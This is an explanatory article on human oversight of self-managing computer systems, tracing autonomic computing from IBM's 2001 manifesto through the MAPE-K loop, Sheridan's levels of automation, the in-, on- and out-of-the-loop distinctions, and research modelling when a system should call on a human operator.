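# Human oversight of self-managing computer systems, from out of the loop to on the loop

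## What autonomic computing is and where a person can stand in it

Autonomic computing is the design of computer systems that manage themselves according to goals that people set. IBM launched the idea in 2001 with a manifesto on the growing complexity of computing, and took the name from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate and body temperature without conscious attention. Much of the later research uses the term "self-adaptive systems" for software that changes its own structure or behaviour while it runs to keep meeting its goals. Companies now pursue a similar aim under the label AIOps, the use of machine learning and AI agents to run IT systems.

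Engineers use three phrases to describe the role of the people who used to do this work. A human is out of the loop when the system decides and acts without a person approving or watching each action. A human is in the loop when the system can't finish its task until a person supplies information, makes a decision or carries out a step. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. These phrases are less exact than they look, partly because "the loop" has meant different things in different fields.

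### The work, and the software that takes it over

The work in question is system administration. A company's website, payroll and stock records run on servers, databases and networks, and somebody has to install the software, connect the parts, adjust the settings, apply updates, find faults and keep attackers out. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) describes how demanding this work can be. A large database product may have hundreds of settings that few people know how to tune, and tuning one part can disrupt another. Merging two big systems can take expert programmers months. A serious fault can take a team several weeks to trace, and sometimes disappears before anyone has explained it. Faults can also happen at any hour, so administrators take turns being on call and may be woken by phone.

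In autonomic computing, a piece of software called the autonomic manager takes over the routine part of managing a system. The managed system can be as small as a printer or as large as a whole application service. Sensors and effectors connect the two. Sensors collect information about the managed system, such as a web server's response time or memory use. Effectors change it, either finely, by altering one setting, or coarsely, by adding a server to a group.

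The manager sits between sensors and effectors and repeats four steps: monitoring, analysing, planning and executing. Engineers call this cycle the MAPE-K loop, after the initials of the four steps and the knowledge they share. IBM's *Autonomic Computing* (2004), a set of lecture slides, describes monitoring as collecting details and organising them into situations that need analysis. For instance, when one failure sets off fifty others, monitoring software can compare the timing of the alarms to work out which failure came first. The manager then analyses the situation to decide whether anything needs to change.

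Planning produces the series of changes to make. In the simplest managers, a rule supplies the plan directly. More elaborate ones keep a model of the managed system, try the change on the model, and go ahead only if the result breaks none of the model's constraints. Execution applies the plan through the effectors, monitoring picks up the effects, and the cycle starts again. The shared knowledge includes the model, the system's history and any instructions people have given. It is never quite up to date. *A survey of Autonomic Computing* (Huebscher and McCann, 2008) points out that a manager can send a remedy to a server that is no longer overloaded.

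People's first role in this design is to set policies, which specify what the system should do or achieve. Huebscher and McCann illustrate the usual forms with a website that has web servers in front and application servers behind. A policy can be a rule, such as switching on more web servers if 95% of them take more than two seconds to respond and spare machines exist. It can also be a goal, such as web responses under two seconds and application responses under one, and the manager then works out how to meet it. But a goal only separates acceptable outcomes from unacceptable ones, so if there are too few machines to meet both targets, the manager has no basis for preferring one shortfall to another.

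A utility function gives the manager a basis for choosing between states, because it assigns each one a single score. If *w* is the web response time and *a* is the application response time, the function *U*(*w*, *a*) scores each pair, and the manager divides the machines in whatever way makes *U* highest. But somebody has to put a number on everything that matters to the choice, which can be extremely hard.

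### Four kinds of self-management

IBM listed four properties that a self-managing system should have. Self-configuration means that the system sets itself up from a statement of what people want. When a new component joins an accounting system, for example, it registers what it can do and the other components adjust to it. Self-optimisation means that the system keeps trying to improve its performance, as when a video service changes a stream's encoding to suit the viewer's changing bandwidth. Self-healing means that it finds and repairs faults, for example by switching to a spare when a part fails. Self-protection means that it defends itself against attackers and against its own users' mistakes, such as deleting an important file.

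Plenty of ordinary software has one of these properties. Video streaming, for example, adjusted to bandwidth before IBM coined the term "autonomic computing". Huebscher and McCann report that researchers increasingly reserve "autonomic" for systems with more than one. Kephart and Chess expected the four properties to merge eventually into a general capacity for self-maintenance.

### A fault at 2 a.m.

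In Kephart and Chess's early example of self-healing, a person still does the last part of the repair. An accounting system installs five new software modules. Within minutes, automatic tests find wrong output in three of them, and the system reverts to its old version. A diagnostic component then uses the log files and the dependencies between modules to infer which of the three is at fault. It sends a report to a software developer, who fixes the module.

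An example makes it easier to see where people can stand. Suppose an online shop's programmers release a new version of the checkout software at half past midnight, and it has a memory leak, which means it fails to free memory it has finished using. Each server has 4.5 gigabytes to spare and loses 50 megabytes a minute. After ninety minutes, at 2 a.m., the first servers run out and crash, and customers can no longer pay.

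In the monitoring step, the manager groups the memory readings, crashes and failed payments as a single problem. In the analysis step, it finds that every failing server runs the new version, while a few servers still on the old one are healthy. In the planning step, it considers several remedies. Restarting the servers would keep them running for another ninety minutes, and adding servers would also only delay the failures. Returning to the previous version, called a rollback, would remove the cause, so the manager plans to do this a few servers at a time to keep the shop partly open. In the execution step, it reinstalls the old version, and the next round of monitoring shows steady memory use.

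Everything in that account could happen with a person in any of the three positions. The difference lies in who does what.

| | Out of the loop | In the loop | On the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who detects the fault | The manager | The manager, which alerts an engineer | The manager, which alerts an engineer |
| Who decides on the rollback | The manager, under its policy | The engineer | The manager, under its policy |
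| Who carries it out | The manager | The manager once the engineer approves, or the engineer | The manager |
| Who can stop it | Nobody while it runs | The engineer, by withholding approval | The engineer, by halting or reversing it |
| What happens if the engineer sleeps through the alert | There is no alert, and the rollback goes ahead | The shop stays down | The rollback goes ahead |

The bottom row is probably the quickest test of which arrangement a company really has. If the person doesn't respond, the system goes ahead when they are on the loop but takes no action when they are in it.

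On a quiet night, the software does the same things in the table's "on the loop" and "out of the loop" columns. The only difference is whether an engineer is awake, understands the situation and has a working stop control before the rollback finishes. If the rollback takes four minutes and the engineer needs ten to reach a laptop, the engineer is effectively out of the loop.

This would matter if, for example, the new release had also changed the shop's storage format for orders, so that the old version could not read any order placed since half past midnight. A rollback would then stop the crashes but lose those orders. An engineer who knew about the change could refuse to approve the rollback, or halt it if there was still time. With nobody in either position, the orders would survive only if someone had already written a rule about storage formats.

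A person in the loop can also do more than approve actions. The engineer might answer a question from the manager, such as whether the release affected the stored orders, and then leave it to continue alone. Huebscher and McCann note that some conflicts between rules appear only while the system is running, and that a human may then have to settle them.

### Where the phrases come from

The vocabulary is older than autonomic computing, and much of it comes from work on remote-controlled machines. In the 1970s Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied undersea vehicles that people operated from the surface. Steering every movement of a mechanical arm through murky water over a delayed, noisy link was slow and clumsy, and fully independent robots were not yet possible. Sheridan and his colleagues worked on an intermediate arrangement called supervisory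 control. In this arrangement, a computer runs the vehicle for short periods under restricted conditions while a person monitors it from a distance and sometimes takes direct control or reprograms it.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of a 1978 drawing of this arrangement and suggests that it may be one of the earliest to show a loop of this kind. Signals run from the vehicle's sensors to a controller and back to its motors, and a longer circuit includes the human operator. The paper calls this a real case of a human in the loop. By the definitions now common in computing, though, Sheridan's operator would mostly be *on* the loop, since the computer acts by itself and the person watches and steps in. Some people still use the older, wider sense of "in the loop", which is one reason two engineers can use the phrase to mean different amounts of human control.

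*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out the field's best-known scale of automation, which has ten levels. At level one the person does everything, and at level ten the computer decides everything and ignores the person. The middle levels are the most relevant to the shop. At level five the computer carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, which is a human in the loop. At level six the person has a limited time to veto before the computer acts, and at level seven the computer acts and then reports. People use "on the loop" for both levels six and seven, although a chance to veto the rollback is much more useful than a report after it.

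A single number per system is too coarse, however, because a system can be highly automatic in noticing faults and not at all automatic in fixing them. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore divided the work into four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Designers can automate each to a different degree. The four classes correspond closely to monitoring, analysing, planning and executing, so the model applies to autonomic computing almost unchanged. At the shop, an engineer who must approve the rollback is out of the loop for the first two steps, in it for the third, and perhaps out of it again for the fourth. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. The engineer who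 used to look for faults now judges proposals about faults, which takes a different skill.

"Out of the loop" acquired a second meaning in research on pilots and other operators of automated equipment, where psychologists used it for people who had lost track of what the machine was doing and so performed badly when they had to take over. In autonomic computing, by contrast, a person is out of the loop because the designers arranged it that way.

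American military planners were using the phrase "on the loop" by 2009, when the Air Force approved a long-range plan for unmanned aircraft (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force leaders roll out UAS flight plan*, 2009). They expected faster computers to shift people from making each decision to monitoring how the aircraft carried decisions out, with the power to override the machine or change how much freedom it had. Colonel Brandon Baker, who directed the service's work on remotely piloted aircraft, later described taking the pilot out of the loop of flying one aircraft and putting the pilot on the loop, in charge of a fleet of small aircraft that largely fly themselves (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Keeping the Human Involved*). A human would still make the decisions on airstrikes, and so would stay in the loop for the use of weapons.

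### Being informed and being in control

Wilson and colleagues think the whole vocabulary does more harm than good. Their word "humanwashing", modelled on "greenwashing", describes language that makes an automated system sound safe by mentioning a human without disclosing what that human can do. They argue in part that "in the loop" is ambiguous. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague in the loop means keeping them informed, normally without expecting them to act. In a control loop, information flows in from sensors, instructions flow back to the machinery, and a person in the path can alter what happens. Talk of a human in the loop can therefore reassure readers that a person has some control when that person is only kept informed. They observe that writers usually use "on the loop" to mean that a person could intervene but does not have to.

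They also argue that most AI decision systems contain no loop. A program that screens patients or flags loan applications takes in data from many places and produces a decision, which does not routinely flow back to where the data came from. This objection applies much less to autonomic computing, where the loop is built into the system. The manager reads the servers' memory, changes the servers, and reads their memory again.

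The ambiguity does apply here, however. If the shop's engineer receives a message at 2:05 saying that a rollback finished at 2:04, the engineer was in an information loop but not a control loop, even if the company's documents say otherwise. Wilson and colleagues want researchers to ask who takes part, what those people can see, when they can intervene, and whether intervening has any effect. These questions apply to any self-managing system, and their answers are more useful than the label.

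### Five parts of governance

A person's position in the loop also describes only part of what they do with such a system. In the short essay *Automation*, Sheridan divided the supervisor's job into six functions: planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience. Only some of these happen while the machine is running. The list describes an individual's work and covers little about the surrounding organisation, which has to decide how far to trust the machine and who takes the blame.

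People govern a self-managing system in five ways: they set its policy, grant it authority, supervise it, override it, and answer for the results. The authority may extend to advising, investigating, or changing live systems. At an online shop, setting policy means deciding that an old version of the checkout is better than no checkout. Granting authority means deciding whether the autonomic manager can perform rollbacks without asking or only propose them. Answering for the results means explaining to customers what happened to their orders.

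A person can be out of one loop and in charge of another, as the founders of autonomic computing intended. Kephart and Chess expected automation to arrive in stages, first gathering information for administrators, then suggesting actions, then making the lower-level decisions itself, while people made fewer and higher-level ones. Humans would supply the goals throughout. Kephart and Chess warned that such systems would greatly reduce human error in general but greatly magnify the consequences of any error in the goals. The engineer asleep at 2 a.m. is out of the loop for the rollback, but may have written the rule that triggered it, and at 9 a.m. may have to account for the missing orders.

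## The case for taking people out of routine operation

Paul Horn, IBM's director of research, introduced autonomic computing in a speech at Harvard in March 2001, and the company published his argument as a manifesto that October. Horn believed the industry was working on the wrong problem. Processors, disks and networks kept getting faster and cheaper, and companies used the gains to build ever larger systems that people had to keep running. Some operating environments already had more than 30 million lines of code, written by over 4,000 programmers. He proposed building systems that managed themselves, and thought engineers could do this without giving a machine anything like human intelligence.

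### Why the work had outgrown the people

The argument is strongest as a series of points that each hold even if the previous problem is solved. Even if companies could hire enough administrators, the systems would be too complicated for them to understand. Administrators who did understand the systems would still react too slowly, and even with enough knowledge and time they would make mistakes.

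Kephart and Chess argued that as systems become more interconnected, their architects can foresee less of how the parts will interact, and must leave the rest for people or software to handle while the system is running. Work therefore moves from design, when people have months, to live operation, when they may have seconds. They concluded that self-management was the only option left.

Horn admitted the paradox that engineers have to make systems more complicated to make them simpler for the people who use them. An autonomic manager is one more program that can fail and that somebody has to understand, so the argument works only if the manager hides more complexity than it adds. Horn had precedents in the internet's routing protocols, which already directed traffic with little human help, and in mainframes with built-in self-diagnosis, which were working 99.999% of the time, or all but about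 five minutes a year. His proposal to manage whole networks of equipment from different makers as one system was more ambitious than either.

The argument from speed is stronger where it applies. Horn pointed out that a single server can have hundreds of possible configurations, and that a large company may need to change the settings of thousands of servers within minutes or seconds. Nobody can compare that many combinations in that time. Spacecraft are a more extreme case. Huebscher and McCann explain that a signal takes so long to reach a deep-space probe and return that mission control can't help in a sudden emergency, so the probe has to make some critical decisions itself.

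But many administrative decisions are slow. A company can take a week to decide whether to install a new version of its database. Even for fast decisions, the argument only rules out having a person approve each one as it comes up. People could still decide in advance which actions to permit.

Horn cited estimates that supporting a billion people and millions of businesses on the internet could take over 200 million IT workers, or one for every five people online. The United States already had hundreds of thousands of unfilled IT jobs. Sterritt and Hinchey, in *Why Computer-Based Systems Should be Autonomic* (2005), report that IBM alone was adding about 15,000 people a year to its service organisation. They also cite an estimate that people outside IT departments each spent about 205 hours a year on hidden support work, such as looking after their own computers and helping colleagues. At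 $50 an hour, that came to more than $10,000 per person.

The figure of 200 million administrators works best as a reductio ad absurdum. No economy could supply that many, so each machine has to need less labour. That doesn't mean it has to need none, or that machines have to act without approval. Better tools might be enough, if they let one administrator with ordinary skills do the work of several experts.

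Ganek and Corbi make the argument from error in *The dawning of the autonomic computing era* (2003), an overview of IBM's programme. They cite figures attributing about 40% of computer outages to operator error. They attribute these errors to systems that were too hard to understand and to the need to make decisions about problems in seconds, rather than to poor training. By one estimate, an hour of downtime after a security incident could cost a brokerage $4.5 million.

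The 40% figure covers the outages that operators caused but not the ones they prevented. Ganek and Corbi also report a survey of 1,867 people in which software faults were among the most frequently cited causes of outages. An autonomic manager is also software, so automation could replace some operators' mistakes with programmers' mistakes, or with mistakes in the goals that people set.

### The heartbeat and the switchboard

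Horn explained the idea with analogies to the body and to the telephone network, and they point in different directions.

Horn took other lessons from the nervous system besides its ability to keep the body near 98.6°F without conscious effort. He argued that a faster heartbeat without faster breathing would be disastrous, and that a self-managing storage system is likewise of limited use if nobody can manage the systems that search its data. Bodily systems also "escalate" to a higher level when they need help. In the fight-or-flight response, adrenaline prepares the body before the person is aware of any danger, but on Horn's account the conscious mind still decides whether to stay or run.

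Autonomic computing differs from the nervous system in where its goals come from. Body temperature stays near 98.6°F for life without anyone choosing it, but a company sets its own targets and keeps changing them. An online shop may want fast pages at any price in December and low costs in January. People therefore have to supply a policy, which has no equivalent in the nervous system. The software is also much newer than the body's reflexes. The checkout software in the earlier example had been running for ninety minutes when it crashed at 2 a.m., while reflexes evolved over millions of years.

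People can't stop their hearts at will. Breathing is a closer match for a system with a human on the loop, because it runs by itself but a person can take it over for a while. Kephart and Chess suggested that designers learn from the way societies and economies govern themselves, as well as from biology.

The telephone is a better precedent for the staffing argument, because automation there prevented a labour shortage. In the 1920s operators connected calls by hand, and telephone use was growing so fast that people feared there would not be enough trained operators. Automatic switches let the Bell System meet the demand without running out of operators. Horn set this beside a chart showing that a century and a half of machinery and better crops had cut the labour needed to produce 100 bushels of wheat from 300 hours to 3. Kephart and Chess expected that people would one day find moving data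 between machines as uninteresting as routing a phone call.

But connecting a call is unusually easy to specify, because the number a caller dials completely describes the result they want. A wrong connection is obvious at once and spoils only one call. An instruction like "keep the shop running" describes the result much less completely, and a bad change to a shared database can damage thousands of orders before anyone notices.

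The analogy also fits badly with the idea that people would move up to better work. When callers began dialling for themselves, they took over part of the operator's job, and the telephone company needed fewer operators for each call.

### What "out" meant in 2001

Horn's most specific scenario is a future company that sells computing as a utility to customers ranging from large corporations to households. Its systems automatically balance work across all its equipment and keep spare copies of customers' data. Over 95% of the administration is automatic, and administrators deal only with exceptional problems.

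The 95% comes from a caption to an imagined scenario, so it is an aspiration, and Horn didn't specify what it is 95% of. The share of tasks automated could be very different from the share of working time saved. If a team handles a hundred tasks a week, of which 95 take five minutes each and five hard ones take four hours each, automating the 95 short tasks would save only about 28% of the working time. The five hard tasks would also go to people who no longer got practice from doing the other 95.

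In Horn's other scenarios, people keep a good deal of authority. A retail chain's system reroutes stock and adjusts prices under management's rules. When the chain buys a competitor, administrators make the business and policy decisions that complete the merger of the two companies' computer systems. In a medical emergency abroad, software finds the patient's records and obtains the insurer's approval, while doctors review the patient's prescriptions and change the anaesthetic plan.

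Horn wrote that customers wanted to set the business policy and leave the system to work out the details. In one of his examples, the owner tells the system to watch the company's competitors and, wherever they are winning, to change prices and the supply chain in response. After that one instruction, the system could change thousands of prices without anyone approving them. The owner sets the goal but is out of the loop for the actions. This is probably the clearest example of what the founders meant by taking people out.

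Experts would write the first rules for repairing faults, although Horn expected the systems to discover more rules by themselves.

### The route there

IBM's researchers proposed making this change in stages. Kephart and Chess described systems that would first collect information, then advise people, and later make decisions. Ganek and Corbi set out a more detailed sequence of five levels for companies planning the change. Service levels, which appear in the fourth row below, are promises about performance, such as loading a page within two seconds.

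| IBM's level | What the software does | What the staff do | Nearest stage in Kephart and Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic | Runs each part of the system separately | Set up, monitor and replace each part | None |
| 2. Managed | Gathers data from many systems onto fewer screens | Analyse the data and act | Collecting information |
| 3. Predictive | Recognises patterns and recommends actions | Approve and start the actions | Advising |
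| 4. Adaptive | Takes the actions itself | Manage performance against the agreed service levels | Taking lower-level decisions |
| 5. Autonomic | Runs everything under business policies | Monitor business processes and change objectives | Leaving people fewer and higher-level decisions |

At levels 2 and 3, people are in the loop because nothing happens until they act. They leave the loop at level 4, which Nextgov's *IBM's autonomic goals* (2004) describes as the ability to correct problems without manual intervention.

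Whether anyone is then *on* the loop depends on details that the levels don't specify. In one of Ganek and Corbi's examples, software predicts that an application server is about to freeze, because its readings resemble past cases in which a temporary data store was too small. The software changes the setting without interrupting the service and then reports the change to the administrator, who had no chance to object, which is level seven on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

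Level 3 already provides some of what the founders wanted, even though staff still approve every action. Ganek and Corbi list its benefits as less dependence on deep skills and faster, better decisions. The shortage of experts is therefore partly a reason to give staff good advice. Of the founders' reasons, only speed strictly requires a company to go on to level 4, and only for decisions that can't wait for approval.

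In both accounts, progress depends on trust as well as technology. Kephart and Chess expected people to hand over decisions as their trust in the systems grew, and Ganek and Corbi expected the same as people became more comfortable with the systems' advice. But people can become comfortable with an unreliable system, and neither article includes a test for when trust is justified, such as how many recommendations a system must get right before it may act on them.

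### Fewer people, or people with higher work

The founders can be read as wanting either to remove people from running computers or to move them up from operating the machinery to deciding what it is for.

There is good evidence for the first reading. Horn described the ultimate goal as closing the gap between what customers want and what the computers do, without involving users in how the computers do it. He thought the best measure of success would be customers who think about their computer systems about as often as they think about their heartbeat. Irving Wladawsky-Berger, who led the launch of the project in IBM's server business, wanted a system short of computing power to get more itself instead of looking for people to step in. Robert LeBlanc, the head of IBM's Tivoli software division, was more direct about jobs, and ITBusiness.ca reported him as saying that companies could reduce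 the number of people who maintain their systems.

The second reading has at least as much support. Kephart and Chess left the goals to people and also expected people to step in when the software could not solve a problem. If a system found a fault that no known software patch would fix, it would alert a programmer. If it had too few resources to meet its goals, it would explain the problem to human operators and offer them alternatives. Two years later, *Research Challenges of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart, 2005) kept human objectives in the definition of the field and added that people would need new ways to monitor, visualise and control the systems.

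Some of the conflict disappears when we distinguish customers from administrators. Horn's lines about the heartbeat and about not involving the user concern customers, who never wanted to run computers. He left administrators the exceptional problems. But most of IBM's customers were companies with their own administrators, so a customer that could forget about its computers would presumably need fewer administrators.

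The rest of the conflict comes from confusing how many people a company employs to run its systems with how much authority people have over those systems. A company could cut its administrators from fifty to five and still have people decide every goal, limit and exception. The second reading is right about authority, because the founding texts consistently leave goals to people, but the first is closer on staffing, since lower labour costs were a large part of what IBM was selling.

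"Moving people up" also describes roles better than it describes individuals. Ganek and Corbi list the skills that staff need at each level. At level 1 these are specific to one kind of machine, and by level 5 they include cost-benefit analysis and the use of financial tools. The way an IT department is judged also changes, from how long it takes to fix a problem to how well the business does. Someone who has spent ten years tuning databases isn't automatically qualified for the higher role, and the company may well give it to somebody else.

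### Supervision, the thin part of the plan

The founders said much more about goals and exceptions than about supervision. Kephart and Chess described "sentinel" components that would monitor other components and send alerts when they failed, so software would do much of the monitoring too. In Ganek and Corbi's account of level 5, people monitor business processes. They might see that sales had fallen, but only some time after the change that caused it.

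More than a year before the manifesto, the computer scientist David Tennenhouse, in *Proactive Computing* (2000), called for moving humans out of the interactive loop and into supervisory and policy-making roles. He described people in these roles as "above the loop". His reasons resemble Horn's, with more emphasis on numbers. The world was installing at least eight billion processors a year, most of them inside other objects, compared with about 150 million laptops, desktops and servers. Nobody could pay attention to each one. Many would also react faster than people can, as antilock brakes already did. Tennenhouse left open how a person should deal with a system that responds faster than they do.

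He and two colleagues at Intel later replied to IBM in the company's own journal. *Comparing autonomic and proactive computing* (Want, Pering and Tennenhouse, 2003) supported IBM's aims but argued for human-supervised systems, as distinct from human-controlled or completely automatic ones. The person would stay out of the loop as much as possible until the system needed guidance on a critical decision. Their example is central heating. It follows its schedule unnoticed, and anyone who feels cold can override it.

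The example works because the person in the house knows at once that they're cold, and turning up the heating does little harm if they're wrong. Want and colleagues acknowledged that most decisions in complex systems aren't a choice between too hot and too cold. An administrator has no such immediate sense of whether a rollback is a mistake.

NASA's spacecraft were perhaps the best working example of the arrangement. Sterritt and Hinchey observed that missions typically had human monitors, but that in many of them people intervened very little, often only in extreme circumstances. They used this as evidence that computer systems should manage themselves, but it is equally evidence that the builders of the most independent machines of the time still had people monitor them.

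### How later authors told the story

Later summaries tend to keep the automation but say less about the role of people. One of the more balanced, *Engineering Self-Adaptive Systems through Feedback Loops* (2009), explains the prefix "self" as meaning that systems decide how to adapt with little or no interference, but adds that many still take guidance from higher-level objectives. *Modern Computing* (2024) describes systems that decide and act without human interaction to reach their objectives, and mentions only in brackets that users specify those objectives. *AI for Next Generation Computing* (2022) gives the "ultimate vision" as systems that nobody has to configure or update manually, while noting that the level of human control can vary. *The Vision of Self-Evolving Computing Systems* (2022) stays closer to the original, with systems that take over operators' tasks under high-level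 goals.

The shorter versions are not exactly wrong, since the founders did want systems that nobody has to configure by hand. But a reader who knew autonomic computing only from them could easily conclude that its inventors had forgotten about people and that later researchers had to bring people back.

*Guidelines for Artifacts to Support Industry-Relevant Research on Self-Adaptation* (2022) says that early researchers automated tasks and gave people a very limited role, and that humans in the loop later became prominent. Practitioners now want humans on the loop, it says, because a person who takes part in every adaptation becomes a bottleneck. This may well be an accurate account of what researchers chose to study, but it oversimplifies the history of the ideas. IBM's level 3 had people approving each action, and Tennenhouse had put them in supervisory roles before IBM published anything.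 A recent survey, *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025), says that such systems exist to reduce human intervention, but that some human interaction remains essential, particularly if people are to trust them.

### What ten years left undone

Horn had divided the work into two tracks, one to make individual components self-managing and the other to make a company's systems manage themselves as a whole. He warned that the second might be extremely difficult and that nobody yet knew how to do it.

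Four years later the tracks had separated as he feared. Kephart reported a steady stream of new self-managing features in commercial databases, servers and storage, but each product tuned itself by its own criteria, which were often incompatible. A database might try to answer as many queries as possible when the business cared much more about some than others. Repairing a fault automatically after locating it was perhaps the hardest part of self-healing. Researchers had standard tests for a system's speed but very few for how well it configured, healed or protected itself, so it was difficult to show that a system was ready for more independence.

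In *Fulfilling the Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2010), Simon Dobson and colleagues credited the field with many impressive achievements but judged its original vision unfulfilled. They called for a comprehensive approach to engineering whole systems. Without one, an administrator still had to resolve the conflict when a self-tuning database and a self-tuning web server worked against each other.

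## The case for people as participants inside the loop

In 2010 the administrator who stepped in between two self-tuning products was doing work that designers had failed to automate. But some researchers argued from such cases that certain adaptations work better with a person taking part, or can't happen without one, so designers should plan the person's role in the loop.

Cámara, Moreno and Garlan (2015) made this argument quantitatively in *Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems*. They accepted IBM's objections to human supervision but thought a fully automatic loop could produce a worse result than a person would. It also can't make a repair that requires someone to move equipment.

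### Sensor, decision-maker, effector

Cámara and colleagues described three roles for people. As a sensor, a person supplies information that software can't easily collect, such as whether something abnormal is happening. As a decision-maker, a person helps choose the adaptation. As an effector, a person carries it out, because software can't or as a fallback.

An engineer at the online shop acts as a sensor when telling the manager that the new release changed the storage format for orders, as a decision-maker when choosing between a rollback and a restart, and as an effector when driving to the data centre to replace a broken disk. All three roles are in the loop, but only the decision-maker has much control over the outcome. In the paper's main example, the effector gets a text message naming the machine to deploy. That person may have less authority than a supervisor who can stop the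 system but takes no action all night.

### Whether the person can and will do it

A manager that can call on a person needs to predict what will happen if it does. Cámara and colleagues adapted a model by Eskins and Sanders, who had used it to analyse security problems that depend on human behaviour. The model sorts the influences on a person into opportunity, willingness and capability.

Opportunity is whether the person is in a position to act. In the example, the system can call on the operator only when the operator is on site and not busy. Willingness covers passing conditions such as stress and fatigue, while capability covers lasting attributes such as training.

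The model scores willingness and capability from 0 to 1 and multiplies them to get the probability that the operator succeeds. Willingness is (10 − *s*)/10, where *s* is stress on a scale from 0 to 10. Capability depends on training *t*, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is 1 if *t* is above 0.8, *t* if *t* is between 0.4 and 0.8, and *t*/3 if *t* is below 0.4. A well-trained, fairly calm operator (*t* = 0.9, *s* = 2) has an 80% chance of success. A half-trained operator under heavy stress (*t* = 0.5, *s* = 8) has a 10% chance.

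The formulas have a sensible form, but Cámara and colleagues did not derive them from measurements of real operators. The formulas also treat willingness as depending only on stress, but a relaxed operator might ignore a message because the last five were pointless.

### Adding a machine at an energy plant

The example is a system from the company Critical Software that collects readings from devices such as wind towers and solar panels. Computers called processor nodes request the data. Each requesting process waits until a device answers or the request times out, and this waiting is the system's main bottleneck. When new devices join and the existing nodes are full, the plant needs another node.

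Software can switch on a node that someone has prepared in advance, but can attach only new devices to it. A human operator can redistribute old and new devices across all the nodes, restarting some of them, and so makes better use of the machines. In the paper's figures, the automatic method lets the system process 80 more requests per second, and the operator 150 more. Either option adds $1 an hour to the running cost. The system allows 10 seconds for the automatic method to take effect and 50 seconds for the operator. If the operator hasn't succeeded by then, the system falls back on the automatic method.

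Fifty seconds seems optimistic for a person to read a message, work out which devices should go where, restart several machines and deploy another. But the trade-off between a quick partial remedy and a slow thorough one is realistic. A small calculation illustrates it, using rates and delays from the paper and an invented five-minute surge in demand.

| What happens | Seconds of benefit | Extra requests processed |
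|---|---|---|
| Automatic method | 290 | 23,200 |
| Operator succeeds | 250 | 37,500 |
| Operator fails, then automatic method | 240 | 19,200 |

For the calm operator with an 80% chance of success, asking yields an expected 0.8 × 37,500 + 0.2 × 19,200 = 33,840 extra requests, compared with 23,200 for the automatic method. For the stressed operator with a 10% chance, asking yields only 21,030, so the system should act alone. Asking is the better choice when the operator's chance of success is above about 22%. But if the surge lasts only one minute, asking even a perfect operator yields 1,500 extra requests, compared with 4,000 for the automatic method.

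### Comparing the two as a game

Cámara and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with a stochastic multiplayer game, a model in which players take turns and chance decides the results of some moves. One player is the system, including its human operator, and the other is the environment, meaning everything the system can't control. On each turn the system scores points from a utility function that weights performance at 80% and low running costs at 20%. If the environment has any choices, it plays to keep that score down.

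A program called a model checker then works through the possible sequences of moves and calculates the highest average score the system can guarantee, whatever the environment does. Here the environment could only advance the clock, so nothing was working against the system, and the calculation is essentially a longer version of the one above. The same method could handle a hostile environment, such as one that slows the network at the worst moment.

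The researchers ran the analysis over 200 time steps for many combinations of operator training and stress. The automatic method always scored 112.75 because it doesn't depend on the operator. Asking the operator first scored over 140 with the best-trained, least-stressed operator and averaged 114.66 over all combinations. It was the better method in about 45% of combinations, and choosing the better method for each combination raised the average to 118.17.

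Choosing the method case by case gains 5.42 points, or 4.8%, over always using the automatic method, and 3.1% over always asking the operator first. The paper describes the average improvement as 8.93 points, or nearly 8%, over either fixed method, but that figure is the average gap between the better method and the worse one.

These averages weight every combination equally, so a trained and calm staff would gain much more than 4.8%, and an exhausted one might gain nothing. They also imply that asking the operator beat the automatic method by about 12 points where it was better, and lost by only about 6 where it was worse. A failed attempt does little harm because the automatic method then takes over. In the analysis, asking the best-trained operators is still the better choice even at a stress level of 8, where they succeed one time in five.

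That probably overestimates the operator. In the model, a failed attempt takes time but leaves the plant unchanged, whereas in practice a tired operator could restart the wrong node and make things worse. The model also overestimates the software, since it assumes that the automatic method always works.

A larger limitation is that the operator's advantage depends on something the software cannot yet do. A better program could probably decide which devices go to which node, which would remove the case for a human effector except where the work is physical. The results also do not apply to people as sensors or decision-makers, since the paper analysed only effectors and left the other roles for later. The researchers had not yet tested the predictions on live operators.

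In a follow-up, *Evaluating Trade-offs of Human Involvement in Self-adaptive Systems*, Camara, Garlan and colleagues (2016) concluded that involving operators "should itself be adaptive". An operator's attention and ability can vary from hour to hour, so a designer can't decide in advance whether the system should involve the operator.

### Users as managed elements

The idea of modelling the user is almost as old as autonomic computing. In their 2005 position paper *&lt;username&gt;, I Need You!*, Kaminski, Agrawal and colleagues proposed applying the MAPE-K loop to the people who use the system. The manager would plan when and how to contact a person, send the message, monitor the reply and update its knowledge of that person. They suggested treating people as "black-box, unreliable managed elements", so that engineers could reuse their existing techniques for managing machines.

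Kaminski and colleagues wanted people to trust self-managing systems, and asked what anyone would look for when hiring a human for the same job. They wanted attention to detail, clear reports, initiative within set limits, and a willingness to seek help with problems that were too hard. An employee who asks for approval at every deviation from routine is not much use. But they also disliked designs that made users passive supervisors, and preferred to treat them as busy partners who would help if the system approached them properly.

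The manager would therefore keep a record of each person's skills, position in the organisation and preferred ways of receiving messages. It would also start with basic facts about people, for example that they dislike frequent interruptions and reply more slowly at weekends. Before asking for help, it would assess how closely the problem matched earlier ones, how urgent it was, and how much harm a wrong decision could do. If the action could be undone and the manager had recently interrupted all the relevant people, it might act and send a low-priority email. If the problem was urgent and the action irreversible, it might send an instant message asking for advice.

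People's answers would also reduce the need for later questions. After dealing with a problem, an engineer could create a new rule by widening the conditions under which the same remedy applied. Kaminski and colleagues thought people would find this easier than writing rules from scratch. They admitted that the rules could become inconsistent, and proposed that every message about a rule let the recipient change or cancel that rule.

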